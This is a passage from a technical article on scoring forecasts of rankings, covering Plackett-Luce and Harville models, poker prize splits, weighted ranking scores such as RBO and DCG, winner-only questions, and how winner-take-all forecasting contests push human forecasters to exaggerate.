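| CBA | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Expected log score | 1.592 | 1.879 | 1.771 |

Matching the winner probabilities scores about 0.29 nats (units of the natural logarithm) worse than reporting the belief itself. It also does worse than calling all six orderings equally likely, which scores 1.792. The matched strengths give the right probabilities for first place but the wrong ones for nearly everything below it.

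The log score is proper, so a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the true belief if the contest allows it. If it doesn't, the forecaster does best by submitting the permitted forecast closest to the belief, as measured by the expected log penalty. Here that forecast makes B the most likely winner, at 0.37, although the forecaster gives B only 0.24, and it cuts A's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.26. Its expected log score is only 0.02 better than that of equal probabilities, compared with 0.20 for the full belief.

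An organiser who reads such strengths as winner probabilities will therefore be misled, even if every forecaster is trying to score well. This does not happen if the forecaster's belief has the Plackett-Luce form, or if the score covers only first place, because n − 1 free strengths can match any set of winner probabilities. Otherwise, the best strengths to submit depend on how many places the organiser scores.

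### Harville's formula at the racetrack

Horse racing provides the longest test of the assumption. Betting odds give a fairly good estimate of each horse's chance of winning, and gamblers want to turn those chances into probabilities for the other places. In 1973 David Harville proposed doing this with the formula above. For horses with winning probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that they finish first, second and third in that order is

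p₁ × p₂/(1 − p₁) × p₃/(1 − p₁ − p₂).

Robin Plackett published the same model in 1975, also with horse racing in mind. Diaconis and Ethier (2020) remark in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* that "Luce–Harville–Plackett–Malmuth" would be a chronologically more correct name, since Luce came first and the poker writer Malmuth later rediscovered the model.

According to *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), bettors as a group estimate a horse's chance of winning well, but they estimate its chance of finishing in the top places without winning badly. In perhaps one race in four, the error is large enough for a gambler to make money even though the track keeps 17% of the bets. Successful gamblers have found those races by applying the Plackett-Luce model to the win bets.

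But it overestimates favourites' chances of finishing second or third, as Victor Lo and John Bacon-Shone found in work cited by *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (Deza, Huang and Metel, 2017). This may be because the model's exponential finishing times are memoryless, so a favourite that has failed to win is as strong in the contest for second place as if the race had just started. In a real race, failing to win is a sign that the horse is having a bad day.

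The corrections replace the exponential times or adjust their consequences. Robert Henery (1981) assumed normally distributed running times. Hal Stern (1990) used gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential as a special case and allows less erratic times. These models lack a simple formula for the probability of an ordering, so they are harder to compute. Lo and Bacon-Shone found a cheaper approximation, which Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2024), in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, place at the end of the line of work that began with Harville. It raises each winning probability to a power λ before sharing out a lower place:

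probability that horse j comes second if horse i wins = pⱼ^λ / (sum of p^λ over all horses except i).

With λ = 1 this is Harville's formula, and with λ = 0 every remaining horse has an equal chance. Suppose four horses have winning probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and one of the outsiders wins. The favourite's chance of second place is 56% under Harville's formula and 52% with λ = 0.8. Third and fourth place each use a separate power.

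Deza and colleagues used this version to bet on the first four finishers in order at a Canadian track, with data on 1,168 races. Because the log-likelihood is a sum over places, they could estimate each power separately from past results. The correction would not fix the running example, because a positive power brings the chances closer together but never reverses their order, and the forecaster believes that B, the less likely winner, is the more likely runner-up when A wins.

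Odds can also improve a model that already estimates strengths from past results, evidently because bettors know things about a horse on the day that those results do not show. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) fits an extended Plackett-Luce model to 6,328 races in Hong Kong with 2,814 horses. A horse's strength in each race depends on a fixed quality and three changing factors. Estimated strength rose with the public's estimate of the horse's winning chance, taken from the final odds (coefficient 0.502), and fell with the weight it carried (−0.139) and a higher starting position (−0.187).

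### Dividing the prize money in poker

In a poker tournament, players who run out of chips are eliminated, and the prizes depend on the order of elimination. The remaining players sometimes agree to stop and split the prize money, so they need to know what each stack of chips is worth. Dividing the money in proportion to chips can give the chip leader more than first prize. When three players remained in the 2019 World Series of Poker Main Event, the prizes left were $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. Hossein Ensan had 63% of the chips, so a proportional split would have given him about $12.7 million.

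The usual solution is the independent chip model, which Mason Malmuth described in 1986. It is the Plackett-Luce model with each player's chip count as their strength. In the 2019 example it gives Ensan $8.388 million, Alex Livingston $6.287 million and Dario Sammartino $5.325 million. Inariba, who works for the poker software company GTO Wizard, describes the model as the standard one in programs that calculate tournament strategy.

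Diaconis and Ethier accept the first step of the model but dispute the rest. In gambler's ruin, randomly chosen pairs of players repeatedly bet one chip on a fair coin, and each player's chance of winning everything is exactly proportional to their chips. The model's rule for second place has no such justification, so they checked it by calculating the chances of different elimination orders in this game.

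The chip model's largest errors are for rare elimination orders. Suppose one player has 298 chips and two others have one each. Under the chip model, the leader has a 1 in 45,000 chance of being eliminated first. In gambler's ruin, the chance is about 1 in 3 million, because the leader would have to lose almost everything while the other two players survived. Across all divisions of 300 chips among three players, the gambler's ruin probability of an elimination order ranges from about 0.015 to 1.15 times the chip model's.

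The difference in average prize money is usually much smaller, since rare orders contribute little to an average payout. In the 2019 example, the gambler's ruin calculation gives Sammartino $5.270 million, about $54,000 less than the chip model. The errors matter more for forecasting, because a log score depends on the probability assigned to the order that occurs. Diaconis and Ethier suggest a correction based on a smooth curve fitted to the ratio between the two models.

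Neither model closely resembles real poker, where players can bet any amount, and Diaconis and Ethier would not be surprised if all such models were inadequate. *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) mentions data from online tournaments that, at first glance, fit the chip model reasonably well on average. An average fit could still hide errors for players with unusually large or small stacks. The same paper notes that the National Basketball Association has used essentially this procedure since 1990 to draw the first three picks in its draft. The model holds there by design, because the league draws one team at a time with fixed weights.

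### Estimating strengths from past rankings

A forecaster with past rankings can estimate strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. These are also the strengths with the best total log score on those rankings. Han and Xu compare versions that use complete rankings, only the first choice in each comparison, or rankings broken into separate pairs, and discuss the trade-off between precision and computing time. They also prove that the estimates approach the true strengths as the number of competitors grows, if the comparisons connect the competitors well enough.

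Holý and Zouhar (2022), in *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, give the formula for how a ranking should change the estimate of each competitor's strength. The formula adds up the probabilities that the model would have chosen the competitor at each place, from first down to the place where it finished, and subtracts the sum from 1. The result measures how much better or worse the competitor did than expected under the model. With the maximum-likelihood strengths, each competitor's results add up to zero over the past rankings.

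Holý and Zouhar illustrate this with three teams, A, B and C, whose log strengths (natural logarithms of strength) are 2, 0 and −2. The expected order, ABC, has a probability of 76.3%. If it occurs, A's surprise is 0.13, because A had an 87% chance of winning under the model. The reverse order, CBA, has a probability of 0.2%. If it occurs, A could have been chosen at all three places, with probabilities of 0.87, 0.88 and 1, so its surprise is 1 − 2.75 = −1.75. B's is 0.76 and C's is 0.98.

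The balance is impossible if A has won every past contest, because its surprise is then positive every time, whatever strength the model gives it. Suppose A has beaten B and C in three contests, and B and C have a combined strength of 1. The probability of three wins is 0.75 if A's strength is 10, 0.97 if it is 100 and 0.997 if it is 1,000. The likelihood always rises with A's strength, so the best estimate is infinite. The forecast would then give A a 100% chance of winning next time, and its log score would be infinite if A lost.

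The likelihood has a unique maximum only if, however we divide the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has finished ahead of someone in the other at least once. A group whose members regularly beat each other still fails this test if none of them has ever beaten anyone outside it. In the follow-up study *Analyzing and Forecasting Success in the Men's Ice Hockey World (Junior) Championships*, Holý (2024) had to remove Austria, France, Japan and Ukraine from the junior data because none of them had ever finished ahead of any of the remaining teams, so their log strengths would have been minus infinity.

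Leaving competitors out is a poor option if one of them might win the next contest. Holý and Zouhar mention a method that adds a small penalty to the likelihood, which keeps every strength finite. The forecaster still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the forecast winning probability of a competitor that has never lost depends heavily on that choice.

### Strengths that change over time

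Past rankings lose value as competitors improve or decline. Holý and Zouhar let each team's strength move after every tournament in response to its result. In their model, which works with log strengths,

new log strength = team constant + α × surprise + φ × old log strength,

plus a small term for the host country. The number α controls how strongly a surprising result changes the estimate. The number φ controls how long the change lasts. If φ is between 0 and 1, a team gradually returns to its long-run level. If φ is 1, the changes are permanent, and strength follows what statisticians call a random walk.

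They fitted the model to the 22 Ice Hockey World Championships from 1998 to 2019. Each had 16 teams, and 24 teams appeared at least once. The estimates were α = 0.392 and φ = 0.506, so about half of any change in a team's strength remained a year later. Hosting the championship seemed to help slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Akaike information criterion |
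|---|---|---|
| Strengths return to a long-run level | −611.2 | 1274.4 |
| Strengths never change | −625.8 | 1299.6 |
| Strengths follow a random walk | −625.4 | 1300.9 |

The Akaike criterion penalises models with more adjustable numbers, and lower is better. Letting strengths change over time improves the log score by about 0.66 nats per championship over fixed strengths. This gain is measured on the same results that Holý and Zouhar used to fit the models, so it would probably be smaller on new tournaments.

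The model also gives probabilities for the next championship, if none of the six leading countries is the host.

| Country | Gold medal | Any medal |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 23.5% | 63.0% |
| Canada | 23.4% | 62.9% |
| Russia | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Czechia | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| Sweden | 13.3% | 42.1% |
| United States | 3.6% | 12.8% |

The most likely podium, Finland followed by Canada and Russia, had a probability of only 1.85% because the top five teams were so close in strength. The organisers cancelled the 2020 championship during the COVID-19 pandemic, so these forecasts could not be tested.

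How a model treats absent teams also affects the strengths. Holý and Zouhar counted absent teams as finishing behind all those that took part. South Korea came last in its only appearance, but its strength was finite because it counted as ahead of the absentees. Holý's later study, which covers 1976 to 2024 and treats absences differently, dropped South Korea because its log strength would have been minus infinity. The study also includes player information and youth tournament results. It finds that younger teams do better in the senior championship, and that experience in international tournaments matters more than experience in North America's National Hockey League.

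### When a more flexible model does better

A forecaster with a lot of data can drop the Plackett-Luce form altogether. Shen and colleagues trained a neural network to generate whole rankings by minimising the energy score, and compared it with Plackett-Luce in a larger simulation than the three-item example described earlier. The simulation ranked four items, which gives 24 possible orderings. Each item's score was a nonlinear function of five input variables plus random noise. The Plackett-Luce model had to use strengths whose logarithms were linear in the inputs, so its form was somewhat wrong.

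Two of the four items were near-twins, with typical scores that differed by only 0.1, which is small compared with the noise. In one version of the experiment, all four items had independent Gumbel noise, so the true probabilities had the Plackett-Luce form. In the other, the twins shared the same noise 80% of the time. This hardly changed how either twin compared with a third item, but it raised the slightly better twin's chance of finishing ahead of the other from 53% to 91%.

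No set of strengths can reproduce this. Odds of 91 to 9 require the better twin to be about ten times as strong as the other, which would also make its odds against any third item about ten times the other's. In the simulation, they were only about 1.14 times as high.

Shen and colleagues trained both models on 500, 2,000 or 10,000 rankings and repeated each test 50 times. They measured log-loss (the average log score) on new rankings and Kendall's tau between the most probable ordering and the actual one. Because this was a simulation, they could also measure errors in the full distribution and in the pairwise probabilities.

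| Training rankings | Independent noise | Twins share noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Plackett-Luce better | Plackett-Luce far from the truth |
| 2,000 | close; Plackett-Luce still ahead on the full distribution | neural network ahead on all four measures |
| 10,000 | neural network ahead on all four measures | neural network ahead on all four measures |

With independent noise and little data, the simpler Plackett-Luce model did better than the network, even though its strengths depended on the inputs in the wrong way, because it had the right form for the noise and few parameters to estimate. More data reduced the network's errors but did not fix the Plackett-Luce model's relationship between inputs and strengths. Giving the Plackett-Luce model more flexible strengths made its full distribution slightly less accurate with 500 and 2,000 rankings, and only marginally more accurate with 10,000.

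When the twins shared noise, Plackett-Luce stayed far from the truth at every sample size, because more data cannot fix a wrong assumption about how competitors move together. The neural network also had a better Kendall's tau from 2,000 rankings onwards, so the error affected the predicted order as well as the probabilities.

These numbers understate how much data a flexible model needs, because both methods also used another 5,000 rankings to decide when to stop training. The ice hockey study had 22 rankings. With so few, a forecaster cannot expect a neural network to discover that two competitors will rise and fall together. If the forecaster suspects that they will, it is more practical to keep the strengths, add a shared random term by hand, such as one that raises or lowers two laboratories' scores together, and then simulate orderings from the result.

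## When only first place is scored

Many public questions about AI rankings, like Polymarket's year-end one, ask only who will be first. A forecaster can answer by naming a winner or by giving each competitor's probability of winning, and the two kinds of answer need different scoring methods.

If an organiser awards one point for naming the winner and nothing otherwise, the forecaster in the running example names A, the most likely winner. But A is also the laboratory most likely to finish last, with probability 0.49, and the organiser cannot learn that from the pick.

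If the organiser asks for winner probabilities and applies the log or Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting all three truthfully, because both scores are strictly proper for those probabilities. Neither score depends on who finishes second or third.

An organiser can score picks and probability forecasts on the same scale. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, treats a pick as a forecast of 100% and shows that its Brier score is then 0 if the pick is right and 2 if it is wrong. An organiser could instead reduce every probability forecast to its favourite and score only that. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasters who both favour A always get the same score, even if one gives A 0.40 and the other 0.98.

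### What a multiple-choice question can elicit

Asking who will win is a multiple-choice question about the future. Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied such questions in general, where the responder chooses exactly one answer and is paid based on that answer and on what happens. They worked out when payments can make the truthful answer the best one.

Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, describe the condition geometrically. With three laboratories, every set of winner probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that A, B or C will win. A question divides the triangle into regions, one for each answer. A truthful payment exists exactly when these regions form a power diagram. Each region of a power diagram has a centre, and a point belongs to the region whose centre has the smallest squared distance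 from it, after a fixed number is subtracted for each centre.

The condition rules out some natural questions. An answer's expected payment is an average weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, so an answer that is best under two different beliefs is also best under any mixture of them. Suppose an organiser asks for the favourite but also allows the answer "too close to call" when the favourite leads by less than ten percentage points. That is the truthful answer for a forecaster who gives A and B 50% each, and for one who gives A and C 50% each. An equal mixture of these beliefs gives A 50% and B and C 25% each, so a third forecaster who holds this mixed belief should answer A. No payment based only on the winner can make all three forecasters answer truthfully.

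The organiser can also allow the answer "nobody is above 50%" and give forecasters a reason to choose it when they believe it. The organiser pays 1 for naming the winner, charges 1 for naming any other laboratory, and pays nothing for "nobody". In the running example, naming A has an expected payment of 2 × 0.40 − 1 = −0.20, so the forecaster chooses "nobody".

### The argument for asking only about the winner

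The main argument for winner-only questions is that decisions depend on who comes first. This is true for someone who has bet on first place or a newspaper that will report only the winner. It is less true for a company choosing a supplier, which might be nearly as happy with the second-best laboratory but badly hurt by the worst.

Another premise is that the answer is easy to check. To settle a winner-only question, an organiser only has to separate the leader from everyone else. A full ranking of ten competitors has nine pairs of neighbours, and any of them may be tied. Ties are common in some kinds of ranking. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found that, on average, 72% of the search-result rankings submitted to an annual evaluation between 2009 and 2014 contained ties. However, a leaderboard publishes all its places at once, so checking the lower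 ones takes little extra work. Ease of checking matters more when the lower places take years to settle.

The remaining premise is that forecasters' time is scarce. For ten competitors, nine careful winner probabilities may well be more useful than a rank table of 81 careless numbers. A forecaster could use the Plackett-Luce formula to turn those nine probabilities into a complete forecast, but the result can be worse than assigning equal probabilities, as the previous section showed.

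If all three premises hold, a winner-only question is the right choice. For leaderboards, the disagreement is mostly about the first premise, because checking takes little effort and forecasters can report a few places below the top without filling in a whole table.

### What a winner-only score misses

A winner-only score doesn't reward knowledge about the rest of the field. Suppose a second forecaster has the same winner probabilities as the first but fills in the lower places with the Plackett-Luce formula. Their winner-only scores are identical whatever the outcome, but if the first forecaster's belief is correct, the second does worse on the whole ordering by the 0.29 nats calculated earlier.

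The score also does not depend on how close the result was. If a forecaster gives C a 0.90 chance and A wins, the penalty is the same whether C trails by one point or by fifty. Under the log score, a forecaster who gave 0.90 to the last-placed laboratory gets the same penalty too, if both gave A the same probability. A score on the full order can distinguish the runner-up from the last-placed laboratory, but it still does not measure the margin. An organiser who cares about the margin has to ask for a forecast of the gap in points.

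Ekstrøm and colleagues object to judging tournament forecasts by the winner alone. They cite a forecast that made Germany the favourite for the 2018 World Cup with a 13.5% chance. Germany went out in the first round, so the forecast looked bad, although it had given Germany an 86.5% chance of not winning. This is a strong objection to scoring only the predicted winner. It is weaker against a Brier score for first place, which penalises the 13.5% only slightly, but even that score ignores the forecast's probabilities for every other place.

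Winner-only questions also yield less information per question. Learning the winner among ten competitors gives at most 3.3 bits, while learning the complete order gives up to 21.8. In the running example, an organiser who applies the log score to complete orderings needs about 25 questions to tell the belief from equal probabilities by the two-standard-error test used earlier. Scoring only the winner raises that to about 340, because the belief's expected advantage falls to 0.02 nats. If forecasters name only a winner, without probabilities, the organiser needs about 1,900 questions to tell one who always names A from one who always names C.

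The example is extreme because most of what the forecaster knows is about the lower places. Someone who knows only who is likely to win would gain nothing from a question that also asked about those places.

### Asking for a shortlist

A shortlist takes little more effort than a single name, but "the top two" can mean two things. If the organiser checks whether the winner is on the list, the best answer in the running example is A and C, which contains the winner with probability 0.76. If the list has to match the two laboratories that finish first and second, in either order, the best answer is B and C, with probability 0.49, and A and C is the worst, with probability 0.21.

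In machine learning, the score that checks whether a list of k outcomes includes the winner is called top-k error. Resin points out that it is consistent, but not strictly consistent, for the k most likely outcomes, because it doesn't evaluate the probabilities attached to them.

In Resin's alternative, forecasters list the k most likely outcomes with a probability for each. The organiser divides the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes and applies an ordinary proper score to the completed forecast. Resin tests this on five outcomes with true probabilities of 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The table shows the expected scores of honest answers, where lower is better.

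| Honest answer | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the favourite | 1.000 | infinite |
| Favourite with its probability | 0.688 | 1.386 |
| Top two with their probabilities | 0.587 | 1.053 |
| All five probabilities | 0.586 | 1.046 |

Two probabilities are almost as good as five here. In general, if the total probability left off the shortlist is smaller than every listed probability, the shortlist's expected Brier score is worse than the full forecast's by less than that percentage. If 6% is left off, for example, the expected score is less than 6% worse. The log score has no such limit. So a shortlist with probabilities, scored with the Brier score, works well when time is short and the question is which of many competitors will win.

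If forecasters submit a list of names without probabilities, the organiser should fix the length of the list. Suppose a forecaster is sure that A will finish in the top two, and gives B a 28% chance of the other place and C, D and E 24% each. The F1 score, a common measure of overlap, divides twice the number of correct names by the combined length of the predicted and actual lists. As in an example of Resin's, the forecaster expects a score of 0.64 for naming A and B but 0.67 for naming A alone.

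The organiser could also let forecasters tick every competitor that could win. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) proposes this for people who label data, because several ticks can reveal partial knowledge that a single choice hides. It works when people can rule options out. In the running example every laboratory has a real chance, so the forecaster would tick all three and the organiser would learn nothing.

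### Giving the top places more weight

Instead of ignoring the lower places, an organiser can give them less weight. Ekstrøm and colleagues do this by weighting the cuts of the TRPS, such as "first" or "second or better". If there are T competitors and R places, the weighted score is

wTRPS = [w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w₍R−1₎D₍R−1₎] / (T(R − 1)),

where D_r is the sum over competitors of the squared gaps at cut r, and the weights add up to R − 1. With all the weight on the first cut, only D₁ remains. That is the Brier score on the winner, so the formula gives that score divided by T. If A wins in the running example, it is 0.547/3 = 0.182.

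Ekstrøm and colleagues also suggest giving each category twice the weight of the one below, a scheme borrowed from American college basketball contests. For three laboratories, the weights would be 4/3 for first place and 2/3 for the top two.

Rank-biased overlap is a measure for comparing two lists, and higher is better. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or share only some of their members, such as the results of two search engines. Let A_d be the agreement at depth d, the share of the first d entries that the two lists have in common. Then

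RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …).

The persistence parameter p lies between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains it as the chance that a reader who has looked at one place in a ranking goes on to the next. A small p describes a reader who rarely looks past first place.

For complete lists of three, the agreement is 1 from third place onwards, so RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂) + p². The forecaster can replace A₁ with the probability that the predicted winner is right, and A₂ with the average probability that the two leading laboratories on the list finish in the top two. These probabilities are 0.51 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.70 for C. The expected scores of the two best lists are

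ABC: (1 − p)(0.40 + 0.65p) + p²

CBA: (1 − p)(0.36 + 0.745p) + p².

ABC is better when 0.04 is more than 0.095p, that is, when p is below about 0.42. Above that, CBA is better. At the threshold, the imagined reader looks at 1.7 places on average. Crossing it changes the recommended winner from A to C, even though the forecaster's belief stays the same.

On short lists, a high persistence also gives every forecast a high score. Corsi and Urbano use p = 0.9 to compare search results, but with three laboratories that value gives an exactly reversed list a score of 0.855.

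Ties also need a rule. Suppose the forecast was ABC, and A won while B and C tied for second. Webber and colleagues treat both tied laboratories as second, which gives an agreement of 0.80 at depth two. Corsi and Urbano describe a version that averages over the possible ways of breaking the tie, which gives 0.75. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses the average and also returns an upper limit on the score when part of a list is missing.

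Their software includes a relative of RBO, rank-biased alignment, which weights each competitor by the average of its positions in the two lists instead of comparing sets at each depth. With a persistence of 0.3, the recommended ranking in the running example is ABC under RBO but CAB under rank-biased alignment, so the persistence alone does not determine the recommendation.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) comes from search as well. It gives each item a gain for its relevance and divides by a discount that grows with the item's position in the submitted list. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, write it as

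DCG = sum over items of (2^relevance − 1) / log(1 + position).

The normalised version, NDCG, divides by the best possible DCG, so a perfect list scores 1. To use it for forecasts, an organiser has to assign a relevance to each finishing place. Relevances of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third give gains of 3, 1 and 0. A completely reversed forecast would still score 0.59.

The logarithm puts less weight on the lower positions, but it doesn't affect which list is best. For any discount that grows with position, the best list ranks the competitors by expected gain, highest first. With gains of 3, 1 and 0 for first, second and third place, the expected gains are 3 × 0.36 + 0.34 = 1.42 for C, 1.31 for A and 1.27 for B, so the best list is CAB. The next table keeps the gains for second and third place at 1 and 0.

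| Gain for first place | Best list |
|---|---|
| below 1.75 | BCA |
| 1.75 to 2.75 | CBA |
| 2.75 to 5.75 | CAB |
| above 5.75 | ACB |

If only the winner has any gain, the best list is simply the order of the winner probabilities, ACB.

### Which of these scores are proper for probabilities

RBO and DCG only compare lists, so a forecaster cannot express confidence through them. Weighted TRPS scores a table of each competitor's probability of finishing at each rank. It is strictly proper for the whole table if every weight is positive. If some weights are zero, it is strictly proper only for the cumulative probabilities at the cutoffs with positive weight.

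An organiser who wants to keep RBO's weights can use them with probabilities. For a complete list without ties, the share of wrong entries in the first d places is D_d/(2d), because each wrong entry displaces a right one. Therefore 1 − RBO is, up to a constant, a weighted TRPS with weights proportional to p^(d−1)/d. Applied to a rank table, this formula is a strictly proper score. With p = 0.5, the honest table in the running example has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.38 for the best single list.

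The log score can also give more weight to the top places. As shown earlier, it is the sum of a penalty for the winner and a penalty for each later place given those above it. Multiplying each penalty by a positive weight keeps the score strictly proper, because each penalty is smallest on average when the forecaster reports honest probabilities for that place. If the runner-up counts half as much as the winner and the result is ABC, the running forecast scores 0.916 + 0.357/2 = 1.095.

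| Score | What the forecaster submits | What it elicits |
|---|---|---|
| One point for the right winner | a name | the favourite |
| Top-k error | k names | the k most likely winners |
| Log or Brier score on the winner | winner probabilities | all the winner probabilities |
| RBO or DCG | a list | the best list for the chosen weights |
| Weighted TRPS, all weights positive | a rank table | the whole table |
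| Weighted log score, all weights positive | probabilities over orderings | the whole distribution |

Work on training ranking models gives another reason to collect probabilities. Pu and colleagues discuss the softmax loss, which turns a model's scores into probabilities and applies the log score to the correct item. They cite earlier results showing that minimising this loss also leads to the best shortlists under top-k error and the best order under DCG when each item is either relevant or not. An organiser with honest winner probabilities can therefore work out the best pick, shortlist or DCG list for the winner, but can't recover the probabilities from a pick.

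### Choosing weights from the decision

When the loss from a decision depends on where the chosen competitor finishes, each cut's weight should be proportional to the extra loss from finishing below it. The expected loss is then the sum, over the cuts, of this extra loss times the probability of finishing below the cut. Forecast errors therefore matter most at the cuts where the loss rises most.

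Suppose a company must choose one of the three laboratories as its supplier. It loses $6 million if the supplier finishes second, and another $2 million if the supplier finishes third. The expected loss is 6 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.49, or $4.58 million, for A, $4.98 million for B and $4.44 million for C, so the company should choose C. The costs are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the weights must add up to 2, so an organiser collecting forecasts for this company should use weights of 1.5 on first place and 0.5 on the top two.

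C remains the best choice as long as the loss from first to second place is between 0.75 and 4.75 times the loss from second to third. Below that range the company should choose B, and above it A. A winner-only score fits the case where there is no loss from second to third.

The forecaster's best rank table is the same for any positive weights, so the organiser can publish one table for users who would choose different weights. The best single list depends on the weights, so one list cannot suit all of those users.

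## When only the best forecaster is paid

Many forecasting contests reward only the top finishers. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, gave its best 2% the title of superforecaster, and Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose program best predicted customers' film ratings. In a winner-take-all contest, reporting honestly may not give a forecaster the best chance of finishing first, even under a proper score.

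### How the prize changes the best report

Suppose five forecasters all believe that laboratory A will lead a leaderboard with probability 0.70. The organiser gives a prize to the forecaster with the lowest Brier score and breaks ties by drawing lots. If all five report 0.70, each wins with probability 0.20. If one of them reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster has the lowest score whenever A leads, and so wins with probability 0.70. The false report raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0002.

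The other four can make the same calculation, which pushes the reports towards certainty. But if four forecasters report 100%, the fifth has a better chance of winning with a lower report. Reporting 100% as well would create a five-way tie and give the fifth a 0.20 chance of the prize, or 0.14 if the organiser pays nobody when everyone is wrong. Any lower report wins alone whenever A does not lead, which has probability 0.30. An honest 0.70 has the same chance of winning as 0.40 or 0, so the fifth forecaster has no reason to choose the number carefully.

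When five forecasters all believe an outcome has a 70% chance, they settle into a pattern where four report 100% and one reports 0%. Each of the four wins with probability 0.175, which would fall to 0.15 if that forecaster switched to 0%. The average report is 80%, above the 70% they all believe.

Forecasts of whole orderings are at least as easy to distort. If every rival honestly reports the running belief about A, B and C, a forecaster who shares that belief can lower the probability of BAC from 0.02 to 0.01 and add 0.002 to each of the other five orderings. This report beats the rivals' under both the log and Brier scores unless the final order is BAC, so it wins with probability 0.98. The change lowers the forecaster's expected log score by about 0.004 nats.

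Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Even well-calibrated forecasters will then look overconfident to anyone who treats their reports as their true beliefs, but a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for the exaggeration.

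The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win. Reporting 0 or 1 instead would give her a 0.5 chance of winning.

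Some contestants act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview in which he described modelling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

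Exaggeration does not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are distorted than when they are honest, but they argue that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports. Forecasters who study their rivals also have less time to study the question.

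### Whether a long contest restores honesty

The problem does not always fade as the number of questions grows, though forecasters often assume it does because every exaggeration lowers the expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which each question is about a biased coin. One forecaster knows which way every coin leans, and the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster is most likely to win by hedging towards 50%. If there are at least 32 coins and each lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, reporting 70% for that side throughout gives a better chance of winning than staying close to 90%, even though it lowers the expected score.

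The gain from hedging can be very small, however. With 32 coins and rivals who always say 50%, the honest forecaster loses if ten or more coins land the unlikely way, which happens about once in 1,200 contests. The hedged forecaster loses only if 13 or more do, about once in 180,000. A leader who also cared about an accurate record could stay honest and lower their chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points.

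Monroe and colleagues also proved that in a contest between two people, reports will be nearly honest if each forecaster thinks the contest is fairly even, with a chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%, and is unsure enough about the outcomes and the rival's reports. The bound on the distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so it takes sixteen times as many questions to halve it. But a long contest also reveals which forecaster is better, and the result no longer applies once one of them is far ahead. In a larger field, each forecaster has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters to keep exaggerating. They conjecture that the forecaster with the highest total may still be one of the best, even if the forecasts are distorted.

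### Playing the standings in M6

When forecasters can see the standings, those behind have a reason to gamble and the leader has a reason to copy their forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes this in a football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few matches left, and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the colleague in second place had been submitting.

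M6 provides more systematic evidence, though from its investment contest rather than its forecasts of rank probabilities. The organisers ranked teams by the return on their portfolios relative to its variability. About three quarters of the teams' positions were long, meaning they gained when prices rose, and the rest were short, meaning they gained when prices fell. A team could therefore make its results differ from other teams' by taking more short positions, even if it had no idea which way prices would move.

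Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, calculated how a team should choose its positions if it cares only about finishing first. It should start with mostly short positions. If it takes the lead, it should switch to mostly long positions, so that its results move with those of the teams behind it. If it falls far behind, it should take more short positions.

Staněk tested this strategy against 162 rivals by repeatedly drawing returns and portfolios from the real contest. It finished first with probability 0.059, compared with 0.006 for a portfolio drawn at random from the teams' submissions. In a separate simulation with invented returns, the probabilities were 0.019 and 0.006. The advantage was probably larger in the resampled data because returns during M6 were below their long-run average, which favoured short positions.

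The strategy also finished at the bottom more often, and its average risk-adjusted return in the simulation was negative. A simulated team with real foresight, whose risk-adjusted return was nearly double the market's, had only a 1.5% chance of coming first. An organiser who saw only the winner's name could not tell which of the two approaches the winner had used.

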